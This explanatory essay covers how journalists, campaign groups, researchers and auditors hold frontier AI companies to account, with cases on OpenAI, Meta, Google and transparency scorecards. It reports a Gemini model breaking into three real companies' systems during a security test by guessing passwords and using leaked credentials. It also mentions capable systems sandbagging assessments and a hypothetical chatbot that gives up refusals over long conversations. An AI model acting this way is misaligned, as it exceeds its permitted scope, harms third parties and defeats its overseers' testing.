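# Independent monitoring of frontier AI companies by journalists, civil society and auditors

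## What does it mean for outsiders to hold an AI company to account?

In independent monitoring of AI companies, outsiders try to find out what the companies build, how they run it and whether their public statements about safety are true. These outsiders include journalists, campaign groups, academic researchers and specialist testing and auditing organisations. They focus mostly on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability available.

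Frontier developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. For example, a developer may use a fully trained model only internally, to write code or run experiments. The public cannot test that model, and outsiders may not know it exists unless someone at the company mentions it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the industry, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give such internal use as one reason why tests of public products provide limited information. They also expect companies to publish less about some risks, because describing a system's weak points can help criminals exploit them. Some of the secrecy therefore has a legitimate reason, and outsiders cannot solve the problem just by demanding that companies publish everything.

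### Actor and forum

People use "accountability" for almost any conduct they approve of. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the word a narrower meaning that an observer can check against the facts. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens's later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A developer that publishes long safety reports and answers its critics politely may well have the virtue, but it is subject to the mechanism only if somebody can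 make it explain and justify its conduct.

Two details of the definition matter for AI companies. First, consequences need only be possible, and they can come from someone other than the forum that exposed the problem. In Bovens's example, an audit office can expose waste but usually cannot order anyone to stop it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. Second, the obligation to answer need not be formal. Some forums have no formal power over the actor, which answers to them because it feels it ought to or because silence would look bad. Bovens doubted whether interest groups and members of the public always amount to a full forum, since they often have no means to judge or punish.

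That doubt is stronger for private companies. Bovens had in mind European public institutions, which owe voters an account because they hold power that voters delegated. An AI company has no such mandate. It owes explanations to its shareholders, to customers under contract and to the authorities named in law, and a campaign group that sends it questions may get no reply.

Accountability also differs from transparency, monitoring and trust, which people often mistake for it. Transparency means that information is available. Bovens treats it as only a precondition for accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to read it or the company to defend it. Monitoring means watching a company and collecting evidence, which can go on for years without the company having to explain anything. Trust is a state of mind in the person who relies on the company, and it can be well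 or badly founded. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot supply well-founded trust in frontier developers, partly because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and interpreting them takes expertise.

### Five links

To hold a company to account, outsiders must gain access to evidence, detect the problem in it, interpret the problem correctly and then publish the finding, and some consequence must follow.

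Holding an AI company to account can easily go wrong, as an invented case shows. A developer called Halden sells a chatbot and says it will not help anyone make a nerve agent. In fact, the chatbot stops refusing when a user spreads the request over a long conversation, and Halden's own testers have described the flaw in an internal memo.

Halden's terms of use forbid this sort of probing, and the company suspends the accounts of people who try it. If outsiders comply, nobody learns anything. Suppose instead that Halden lets in an outside tester for a week. The tester asks several hundred standalone questions, the chatbot refuses them all, and the tester misses the flaw despite having enough access to find it. A more patient tester holds long conversations and obtains a set of instructions but, having no training in chemistry, takes them for nonsense and records them as a curiosity. A third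 tester brings a chemist, who sees that the instructions would work, but the contract lets Halden decide what the report says, and Halden deletes the paragraph about them. Finally, a newspaper obtains the memo and prints it. Halden calls it out of date, no authority can order a repair, customers stay, and Halden leaves the chatbot unchanged.

In each version, all the earlier work achieved nothing. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that those before it have held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Several checks run in parallel can be more reliable, provided they do not all fail at the same link.

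In one common exception, a tester tells the company about a flaw privately and the company fixes it. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. This makes everyone safer. But if the finding stays private, the public learns nothing about how the company behaves and cannot judge whether it would have fixed a flaw that was more expensive to fix. Bovens writes that accountability can help an organisation to learn, restrain the abuse of power, and give citizens control, and a private report mostly helps the organisation to learn.

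### Patrols and alarms

For Halden's flaw to come to light, somebody has to look for it, or somebody has to come across it and have a place to report it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these two arrangements police patrols and fire alarms. The paper is about how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses its distinction. In a police patrol, Congress acts on its own initiative and "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to find violations and discourage others. The manual's example is the yearly budget hearing, where agency heads answer questions whether or not anyone has complained.

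In a fire-alarm system, by contrast, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of wrongdoing and seek a remedy. In 2014, for instance, CNN and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and on the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed a law. This kind of oversight involves more than waiting for complaints, because someone must first give outsiders a way to examine decisions and somewhere to take their complaints.

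Auditors work as patrols because they plan their inspections and don't wait for a scandal. Journalists and campaign groups mostly work as alarms, responding to a leak, a complaint or an injury. Researchers do both. A research group that runs the same tests on every new public model is patrolling, though it can examine only what is open to everyone, while an academic who happens on a flaw and announces it is raising an alarm.

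The comparison fails in one important respect, because police officers choose their own route. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Such an inspection may be thorough, but the company being inspected decides when it happens and how deep it goes.

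Alarms have a different weakness, because the person who raises one may be mistaken or have an ulterior motive. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) starts from the three ways an overseer can learn what an expert body is doing. The overseer can look for itself, which is slow and expensive. It can ask the body, which has the information but may prefer not to share it. Or it can listen to an informed third party, who may have reasons to mislead.

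They turn this into a formal model. A legislature must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly where the proposal lies on a line from 0 to 1. Between the proposal and the existing policy, each player prefers the one nearer its own favourite point on the line. The legislature can spend resources to find out where the proposal lies, or it can listen to an informed party who is free to lie. They define learning as the change in the legislature's beliefs under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

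Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new safety policy is harmful. One campaign group protests against every policy, so the overseer learns nothing from its protest and the estimate stays at 20%. Another group, which may be just as loud and sincere, protests against nine in ten harmful policies and one in ten harmless ones. Its protest raises the estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

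*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994), a comment on the model, draws from it three conditions that make an alarm worth believing: the source has made a sacrifice, would be penalized for lying, or is known to share the overseer's interests. An employee who gives up a job to speak meets the first condition, and a newspaper with a reputation to lose meets the second. The third is rarer, because the people who raise alarms are usually affected by the decision. Readers can still allow for a source's bias if they know what it is, and Bawn points out that Congress tends to know what an environmental group or a coal association wants better than it knows the precise effects of current policy.

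It also helps if others can check an outsider's claim. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2023), a study of what voters learn from challengers and interest groups, lists verifiability among the factors that determine how much an alarm achieves. Checking a claim is hard when the evidence is on the company's own servers.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

News reports often use "tested", "verified" and "audited" interchangeably, and companies have little reason to correct them. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as how often Halden's chatbot gives in to users during long conversations. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the study of organisations.) Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. If Halden states that forty chemists spent a month trying to break its safeguards, a verifier would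 ask to see the contracts and logs.

An audit is broader than either. It is an independent examination of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information, and it ends in an opinion. An auditor of Halden would check whether the company had followed its own safety policy or an outside standard. The auditor would ask who read the memo, who decided to release the chatbot anyway, and whether the policy allowed that. Someone with black-box access, meaning the inputs and outputs that any ordinary user sees, can carry out an evaluation but cannot answer these questions. Audits vary a good deal in depth, which Brundage and colleagues grade in four "AI Assurance Levels".

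Outsiders can help an AI company without acting as a check on it. One of the three functions that the Frontier Model Forum lists for third-party assessment is supplementation, in which outsiders lend a developer expertise or extra hands during a busy period of testing. This is useful but closer to temporary staffing than to scrutiny, and the Forum says that its report does not cover auditing. To tell whether the "external experts" in a safety test acted as a check on the developer, a reader needs to know what they were there to do.

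### What independence consists of

Nearly everyone in this field says that outside assessors should be independent. The word covers three separate matters: money, selection and editorial control.

Money is the most familiar source of influence over an outside evaluator. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer content, whatever its staff intend. A second source is selection, the power to choose the evaluator. If Halden can approach five firms and hire the most lenient, paying the fee through a neutral fund adds little credibility. A third is editorial control, the power to decide what a published report concludes and says. This differs from redaction, which removes confidential material before publication. A company can have an excellent reason to redact a recipe for a nerve agent, but that doesn't justify removing the finding that its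 chatbot supplied the recipe.

On all three, developers currently have a good deal of discretion. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. They want assessors to disclose financial ties, contracts to follow standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people to observe a waiting period before moving between developers and assessors. Companies would keep the right to correct factual errors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. This is a known leaning of the sort Bawn describes, and it does not make their proposals wrong.

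More independent monitors tend to have less access. A reporter whom the company does not pay, did not choose and cannot edit is independent in all three respects, but usually sees the least. An evaluator working inside the company may see a great deal, but on terms the company set.

### How a check can fall short

Every method outsiders use to hold AI companies to account is imperfect. Most obviously, checks miss problems. For most checks on AI companies, nobody knows the detection rate, which is the share of real problems found, because nobody has a full list of the problems. Findings also go out of date, since developers change their systems so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A clean report gives false assurance when it raises confidence more than the work behind it justifies, and the public may then be worse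 off than with no report.

Checks also raise false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test that is meant to measure the ability to make a weapon but may measure general scientific knowledge instead. A model could look dangerous on such a test just because it knows textbook biology. Testers who lower the threshold for concern to miss fewer dangers will usually raise more false alarms, and each one makes it easier for a company to dismiss the next warning.

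A company that knows the questions in advance can also game an assessment, preparing for it without becoming any safer, much as a school can drill its pupils for an inspection. The AI system itself may distort the results, since Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform badly on purpose.

Finally, a monitoring body may find the truth but have no power to act on it, though this need not make it ineffective. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but Bovens observes that they can be very effective in securing redress. The officials they criticise know that most such bodies ultimately report to a minister or a parliament.

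## What can journalists uncover, and what follows when they publish?

Journalists, like ombudsmen, cannot order an AI company to change anything, but they can publish information it wants to keep private. They rely on sources and documents from inside the company, and much of their work is deciding which to believe.

### Finding a claim and checking it

Reporters covering frontier AI companies use leaked documents, interviews with current and former staff, court filings and the companies' own statements. A leaked memo is good evidence of what somebody wrote, but it may be a draft or describe a plan that managers later dropped. A former employee can explain what the memo meant in practice, but may misremember or hold a grudge. Court filings are mostly public and lying in them can be punished, but lawyers write them to favor their clients. To corroborate a claim, a reporter looks for a second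 piece of evidence that does not depend on the first.

The news agency Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize for investigating Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces some of the reporting. In November 2025 Horwitz reported from internal documents that Meta had expected to earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He then looked for the same problem outside the documents. One Meta employee had been circulating a weekly report on the advertisers who drew the most complaints. Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters pointed them out. Horwitz also interviewed a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked account had cost a former colleague C$40,000, and a police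 investigator who had traced some of the victims' money.

He also printed the response of Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, who called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a newer one. In a later article on fraudulent advertising from China, Reuters said it could not learn exactly what part Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had played when Meta told an anti-fraud team to pause its work. Readers can trust the rest of a story more when its writers say plainly what they could not find out.

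Once the company confirms that a document is genuine, the debate moves to what the document means. Repetition by other outlets is much weaker confirmation. In 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs compiled *The OpenAI Files*, and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that it draws on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. Such a collection is useful, but a reader who finds a newspaper's allegation repeated there still has only one piece of evidence for it.

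### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that she had seen the papers OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. They included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred former staff from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it.

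Piper's next report made that last claim harder to accept. She published a document of 10 April 2023 which, according to Business Insider, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers that gave sweeping powers to the company handling OpenAI's equity. His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause. Windows Central reported in *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices* that a leaked message from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, dated the discovery of the problem to about a month before the story. The question later came up in federal court, when former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one former researcher, Todor Markov, declared there that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

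OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of the first report. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most of them from it. The remedy cost little, and the people harmed were also people OpenAI needed to recruit and keep. These reasons probably explain the speed better than public anger does.

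OpenAI's release of employees from nondisparagement agreements did not cover those in which the company had made the same promise in return. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported that at least one person said they had lost equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign, and that it was unclear whether they would get it back. Ordinary confidentiality duties also remained. When a group of OpenAI whistleblowers went public the next month, their one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to an explanation in their open letter, which said that other agreements still stopped them from saying more. Whistleblower law can lower the risk of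 speaking out, but it does not remove the fear of losing a job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), believe it punished them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

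In August 2025 Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta told staff and contractors which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. The rules let a chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". Global News carried the Reuters report under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

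The document showed that people at Meta had considered chatbot replies that flirted with children and had written down that they were acceptable. An outside tester with only an account might have got a Meta chatbot to flirt by posing as a thirteen-year-old, but Meta could then have called the reply a malfunction. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these systems, found it frustrating that such documents are confidential, since they are among the best guides to how a chatbot should behave.

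Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, so the reporter's questions had an effect before Reuters published the story. Stone told Reuters that the company had not revised some other passages Reuters had asked about, and Meta declined to share the new version.

Two senators then wrote to Meta. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Zuckerberg the next day to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for Congress, and complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they came to light. Markey cited Reuters and noted that he had already sent Meta a letter about its chatbots in September 2023. The leak gave both men a specific document to ask about. Unlike Reuters, the Senate can compel a company to answer, although a senator's letter does not do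 so by itself.

The outcry over Reuters' reporting on Meta's chatbots was about children, although Reuters had also reported on an adult who came to harm. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford worried that lawmakers would concentrate on age checks and leave lonely or otherwise vulnerable adults with little protection.

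### Three break-ins by Gemini

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies four months earlier. The security firm Irregular had been running a hacking exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from an invented company. That company shared its name with a real one, and the model had internet access by mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one run until it got into a protected system. In two other runs, it used login details it found in a public online repository.

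Irregular told the AI companies concerned in late July. Google stayed silent until the Journal contacted it in mid-September, then confirmed the story. It said the break-ins had not warranted disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty", a scheme that rewards people for finding and reporting security holes. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Jack Cable, who runs a security company. He objected that models were carrying out real attacks outside the bounds of their task, whether or not they caused damage.

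The Journal's article made the incident public, though only in part. It did not bring about the repair, since Irregular said it had fixed all known problems weeks before, and Google said it had contacted the affected companies. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* notes that Google named neither the three companies nor the version of Gemini involved. Google also did not concede that it should have disclosed the incident sooner, so it can still decide for itself which incidents are harmless enough to leave out.

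Google's defence depends on the claim that Gemini stopped each time it identified a target as real. Anews attributes this claim to Google, but Sabin states it as fact. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* makes a different mistake in its headline by calling the victims AI companies, which the other accounts do not. Nearly all of these articles retold the Journal's report and Google's answer to it, although Sabin also obtained separate confirmation from Irregular. A reader who saw them all might wrongly think that several newsrooms had examined the incident.

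### Does coverage change how powerful people behave?

All three stories had some effect, which is partly why people remember them, so they can't show what press coverage does on average. A better test would compare powerful people who get more or less coverage for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, found such a comparison in the US House of Representatives. Newspapers sell around cities, while states draw the boundaries of congressional districts for political reasons, so the two maps fit well in some places and badly in others. In one district of Missouri, 93% of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the district, but only 18% of the Kansas City Star's did, though the Star was the paper people read in its southern part. Papers write more about a representative when more of their readers are that representative's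 constituents. The economists measured the fit for each county, which they called congruence, as follows:

Congruence = sum over all newspapers of (the paper's share of sales in the county × the share of the paper's readers who live in the district)

A county where the News-Press had 75% of sales and the Star had the other 25% would score 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.18, or about 0.74.

In the working-paper version, Snyder and Strömberg (2008), going from a congruence of zero to one went with about 50% more articles on the representative and made voters about 30 percentage points more likely to be able to name a House candidate. Representatives testified before congressional committees 46% more often, or about 1.5 extra times in each two-year Congress. The gap between the two parties' voting records was about a quarter smaller, and federal spending per person was about 10% higher. Real districts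 differ by less than this, with an average congruence of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so a difference of one standard deviation would bring roughly a quarter of these effects.

Greater interest in politics does not seem to explain why voters in well-matched counties were better informed, because they were no better than others at naming a senator or saying which party controlled the House. The results for voters' knowledge also held when new boundaries moved a county into a better or worse match. The link to politicians' conduct is less secure, as Snyder and Strömberg acknowledge. When they looked only at changes in boundaries, the effect on spending shrank to between 3% and 5% and was hard to tell from chance. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2022), in *Television Market Size and Political Accountability in the US House of Representatives*, ran a similar study on local television and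 also found more coverage and better-informed voters in well-matched areas, but a more limited effect on what representatives did.

The 46% figure should not be applied to AI companies. In a well-matched district, a paper's readers are also the representative's constituents and can vote them out. Readers of the Gemini story cannot dismiss Google's managers, and many have no practical way to stop using its products. The coverage also differs. A typical paper ran about 100 articles a year on a representative, many of them about votes and local projects that any reporter could look up. Coverage of an AI company's conduct more often follows a leak and comes in a burst that ends within weeks.

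More federal money for one district is good for that district but may be bad for the country, so the coverage increased attention to the audience's wishes. The study therefore gives some support to a narrower claim, that powerful people adjust when they expect an informed audience that can hurt them, as the staff could at OpenAI in 2024.

### What reporters miss

When newspapers depend on leaks, a developer whose employees are loyal or frightened will get less scrutiny than one whose employees talk, whatever either company does. Leakers also choose which documents to share. Stone, Meta's spokesman, complained that the documents Reuters had seen gave "a selective view" of the company's work on scams. Spokesmen often say this, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the rest of the files. Sometimes readers cannot see even the crucial document. The New Yorker's 2026 profile of Altman described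 some seventy pages of internal messages that Ilya Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, had assembled as evidence against him. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi regretted that the public could not read them. He found the profile mostly fair, but thought some of its framing was meant to make ordinary events look suspicious.

Editors also prefer stories with a villain or a victim. A gradual decline in the quality of a company's safety tests does not make a headline the way "Chatbot flirts with children" does, even if the decline endangers more people. Limited technical access makes this worse. Reuters could check Meta's advertisers because advertisements are public, but the Journal could not rerun Gemini's test or read its logs, and a general reporter might not have understood them without help.

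Errors are harder to catch when a story rests only on what people say. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted someone who said the board had never received it. Neither account is backed by a document. Newspapers correct and occasionally retract their stories, which is more than most companies do with their safety claims, but a correction often reaches fewer people than the original. Nobody seems to count the mistakes in reporting on AI companies, so how often this reporting raises false alarms is as uncertain as how often it catches real problems.

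### Publishers with a stake in the story

Many news publishers license their articles to the AI developers they cover, which use the text to train models or answer users' questions. All three publications above had such ties. Vox Media, the owner of Vox, announced a deal with OpenAI twelve days after Piper's first report. Reuters had been licensing news to Meta for its chatbot since October 2024, ten months before it exposed the chatbot's rules. News Corp, which owns the Journal, signed with OpenAI, a competitor of Google, in May 2024. A suspicious reader could expect Reuters to be lenient with Meta and the Journal to be harsh on Google.

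Other publishers are suing OpenAI. The New York Times sued it and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Mother Jones published a sharply critical article about the limits OpenAI had placed on its outside assessors, and disclosed at the end that its parent organisation is also suing the company and that OpenAI denies the claims. A publisher that is suing a company gains if the public comes to see that company as careless. In 2026, as thezvi notes, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show.

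Editors reply that they disclose these ties and that the people who sell licences have no say over coverage. Vox discloses its OpenAI deal in relevant articles and states that its reporting remains independent. The Atlantic, which signed with OpenAI at the same time as Vox Media, published an article by one of its editors calling such deals a devil's bargain, which is better evidence of separation than any policy statement. Disclosure lets readers allow for the bias, but the notices seldom include the amount of money involved, and readers cannot tell which stories editors decided not to assign.

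Publishers' financial conflicts of interest matter less when the evidence doesn't depend on the publisher. Altman apologised for the clause, Meta accepted that its rules were genuine and Google confirmed the break-ins, regardless of who was paying Vox, Reuters or the Journal. The conflicts matter more when a story relies on unnamed sources and the writer's choice of emphasis. In those cases, it helps that publishers have different interests. If a newspaper that is suing OpenAI and another that sells to it both report the same claim, each with its own sources, neither newspaper's finances can easily explain the claim.

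## What can campaign groups and researchers establish without a company's permission?

Reporters usually need a willing source inside a company. Campaign groups and academic researchers can do a lot without one, because a company cannot easily take back a document it has published or hide the behaviour of a product it sells. They grade companies, compare their promises with their releases, and test products with or without the developer's invitation.

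### How the scorecards work

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored the transparency of ten developers of foundation models, the large AI models on which companies build chatbots and other products. It used 100 yes-or-no questions, and the average developer earned 37 points. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rewrote most of the questions and applied them to 13 companies. Thirty-four questions cover the resources that went into a model, such as training data and electricity, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Each question is worth one point, so a company gains as much by stating how much water it used in training as by publishing the results of its risk tests.

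Seven companies answered the questions themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude model helped with the search and often found information the researchers had missed. Two team members scored every answer separately, agreed in 89% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

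One of the questions is whether the developer runs a public bug bounty that covers its model. OpenAI got the point because it described its scheme in detail, while Anthropic got nothing because it left out some of its scheme's key terms. The scorers did not need to know whether OpenAI pays people promptly or fixes the flaws they report.

IBM came first with 95 points, followed by two smaller companies, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46 (one passage says 43, which doesn't match its stated lead over OpenAI), Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The drop exaggerates the decline, since only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the team deliberately made several others stricter. Cases where a company stopped publishing something are better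 evidence of a decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety itself, and relies much more on judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection, and seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. The experts have no fixed weights to follow, so they may disagree about whether a weak plan for controlling future systems outweighs everything else in its domain. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

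This last step counts the domains equally, even though they contain between four and ten indicators each. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, one indicator in "safety frameworks" would make up 1/24 of the overall grade, and one in "information sharing" only 1/60.

In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the domain that covers plans for AI systems at least as capable as people.

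### What a high score shows

The transparency index measures only disclosure. IBM's score of 95 points is not evidence of how it would handle a more dangerous system. IBM put the total cost of building its Granite 3 model at about $10 million, which is tiny by the largest developers' standards. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want this information before they build on a model. If so, the scores partly reflect who each company's customers are.

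The AI Safety Index includes some evidence of conduct, such as tests of the models by other researchers and reports of serious incidents, but most of its evidence comes from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. Two of the index's indicators are only loosely connected to safety, and a company could reasonably decline to meet either. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe.

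The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, with a grade of only C+. By late August, the company was asking California for stricter rules after AI-related security failures of its own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Those failures do not refute the grade, but they show that ranking first did not mean OpenAI had its risks under control.

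Low scores are more informative. If a company publishes nothing about testing for dangerous abilities, outsiders know they have no grounds for confidence, even if the company does run tests.

Scorecards can also prompt companies to publish information. In 2024 the companies in the transparency index released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions, and every company also graded in 2023 released some. In the 2025 edition, eight of 13 companies described how they guard their models against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit some of these disclosures to the index. But companies can decline to take part. The number that submitted their own reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, and ten of the 23 companies that the team approached do not appear in the results. One said that its staff were too busy. The institute's survey has had a similar response. *AI Company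 Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the previous edition. In 2026 five of nine answered, this time without xAI.

### Comparing promises with releases

Some campaign groups look for a particular broken promise rather than giving companies general grades. They need a written commitment with a condition, evidence that the condition has been met, and a way to see whether the company then kept its promise. The Midas Project, one of the two watchdogs behind *The OpenAI Files*, specialises in this work. In 2025 its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

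In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The group said this also broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high risk level, and the group could find no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before release.

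OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when a model both poses high cyber risk and can work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared this up before the release. Johnston called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. Companies must, in his words, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

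OpenAI and The Midas Project agreed on most of the facts, and neither needed a leak to establish them. They disagreed about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and OpenAI gave its narrower reading at a time when that reading suited it. OpenAI may still be right, because people who draft rules sometimes leave out a condition they had in mind. The Midas Project could not settle the matter by itself. It needed someone with the power to decide, and SB 53 gave that role to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties that might run into millions of dollars. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune also revised its story soon after publication, changing the headline and moving OpenAI's denial higher up.

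Commitment tracking gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because only a precise promise can be clearly broken. The Midas Project could not clearly show, for example, that a company had broken a promise to "take safety seriously". A company can also withdraw a promise before it becomes inconvenient. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Someone who compared the companies' conduct only with their current documents would find no breach, so trackers also have to keep the old versions and report the changes.

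### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics who work from public documents can still face legal trouble. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI and then received subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) from it in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reports that Johnston learned of his subpoena when his roommate texted him that a man was knocking on the door with legal documents.

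Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received two subpoenas from OpenAI, one for Encode and one for himself. Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, publicly accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's part in founding Encode, and any communications with him or with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin answered that no such documents existed (thezvi, *OpenAI #15*). He also said that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53 while the legislature was debating the bill. OpenAI wanted a list from Johnston of everyone who had funded The Midas Project. Johnston said that if the company had asked, he would gladly have told it that he had never taken money from Musk.

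Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. According to The Decoder, he explained that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. He said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, that OpenAI was not suing Calvin or Encode, and that it had never opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other rules. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) also describes him as presenting the subpoenas as routine.

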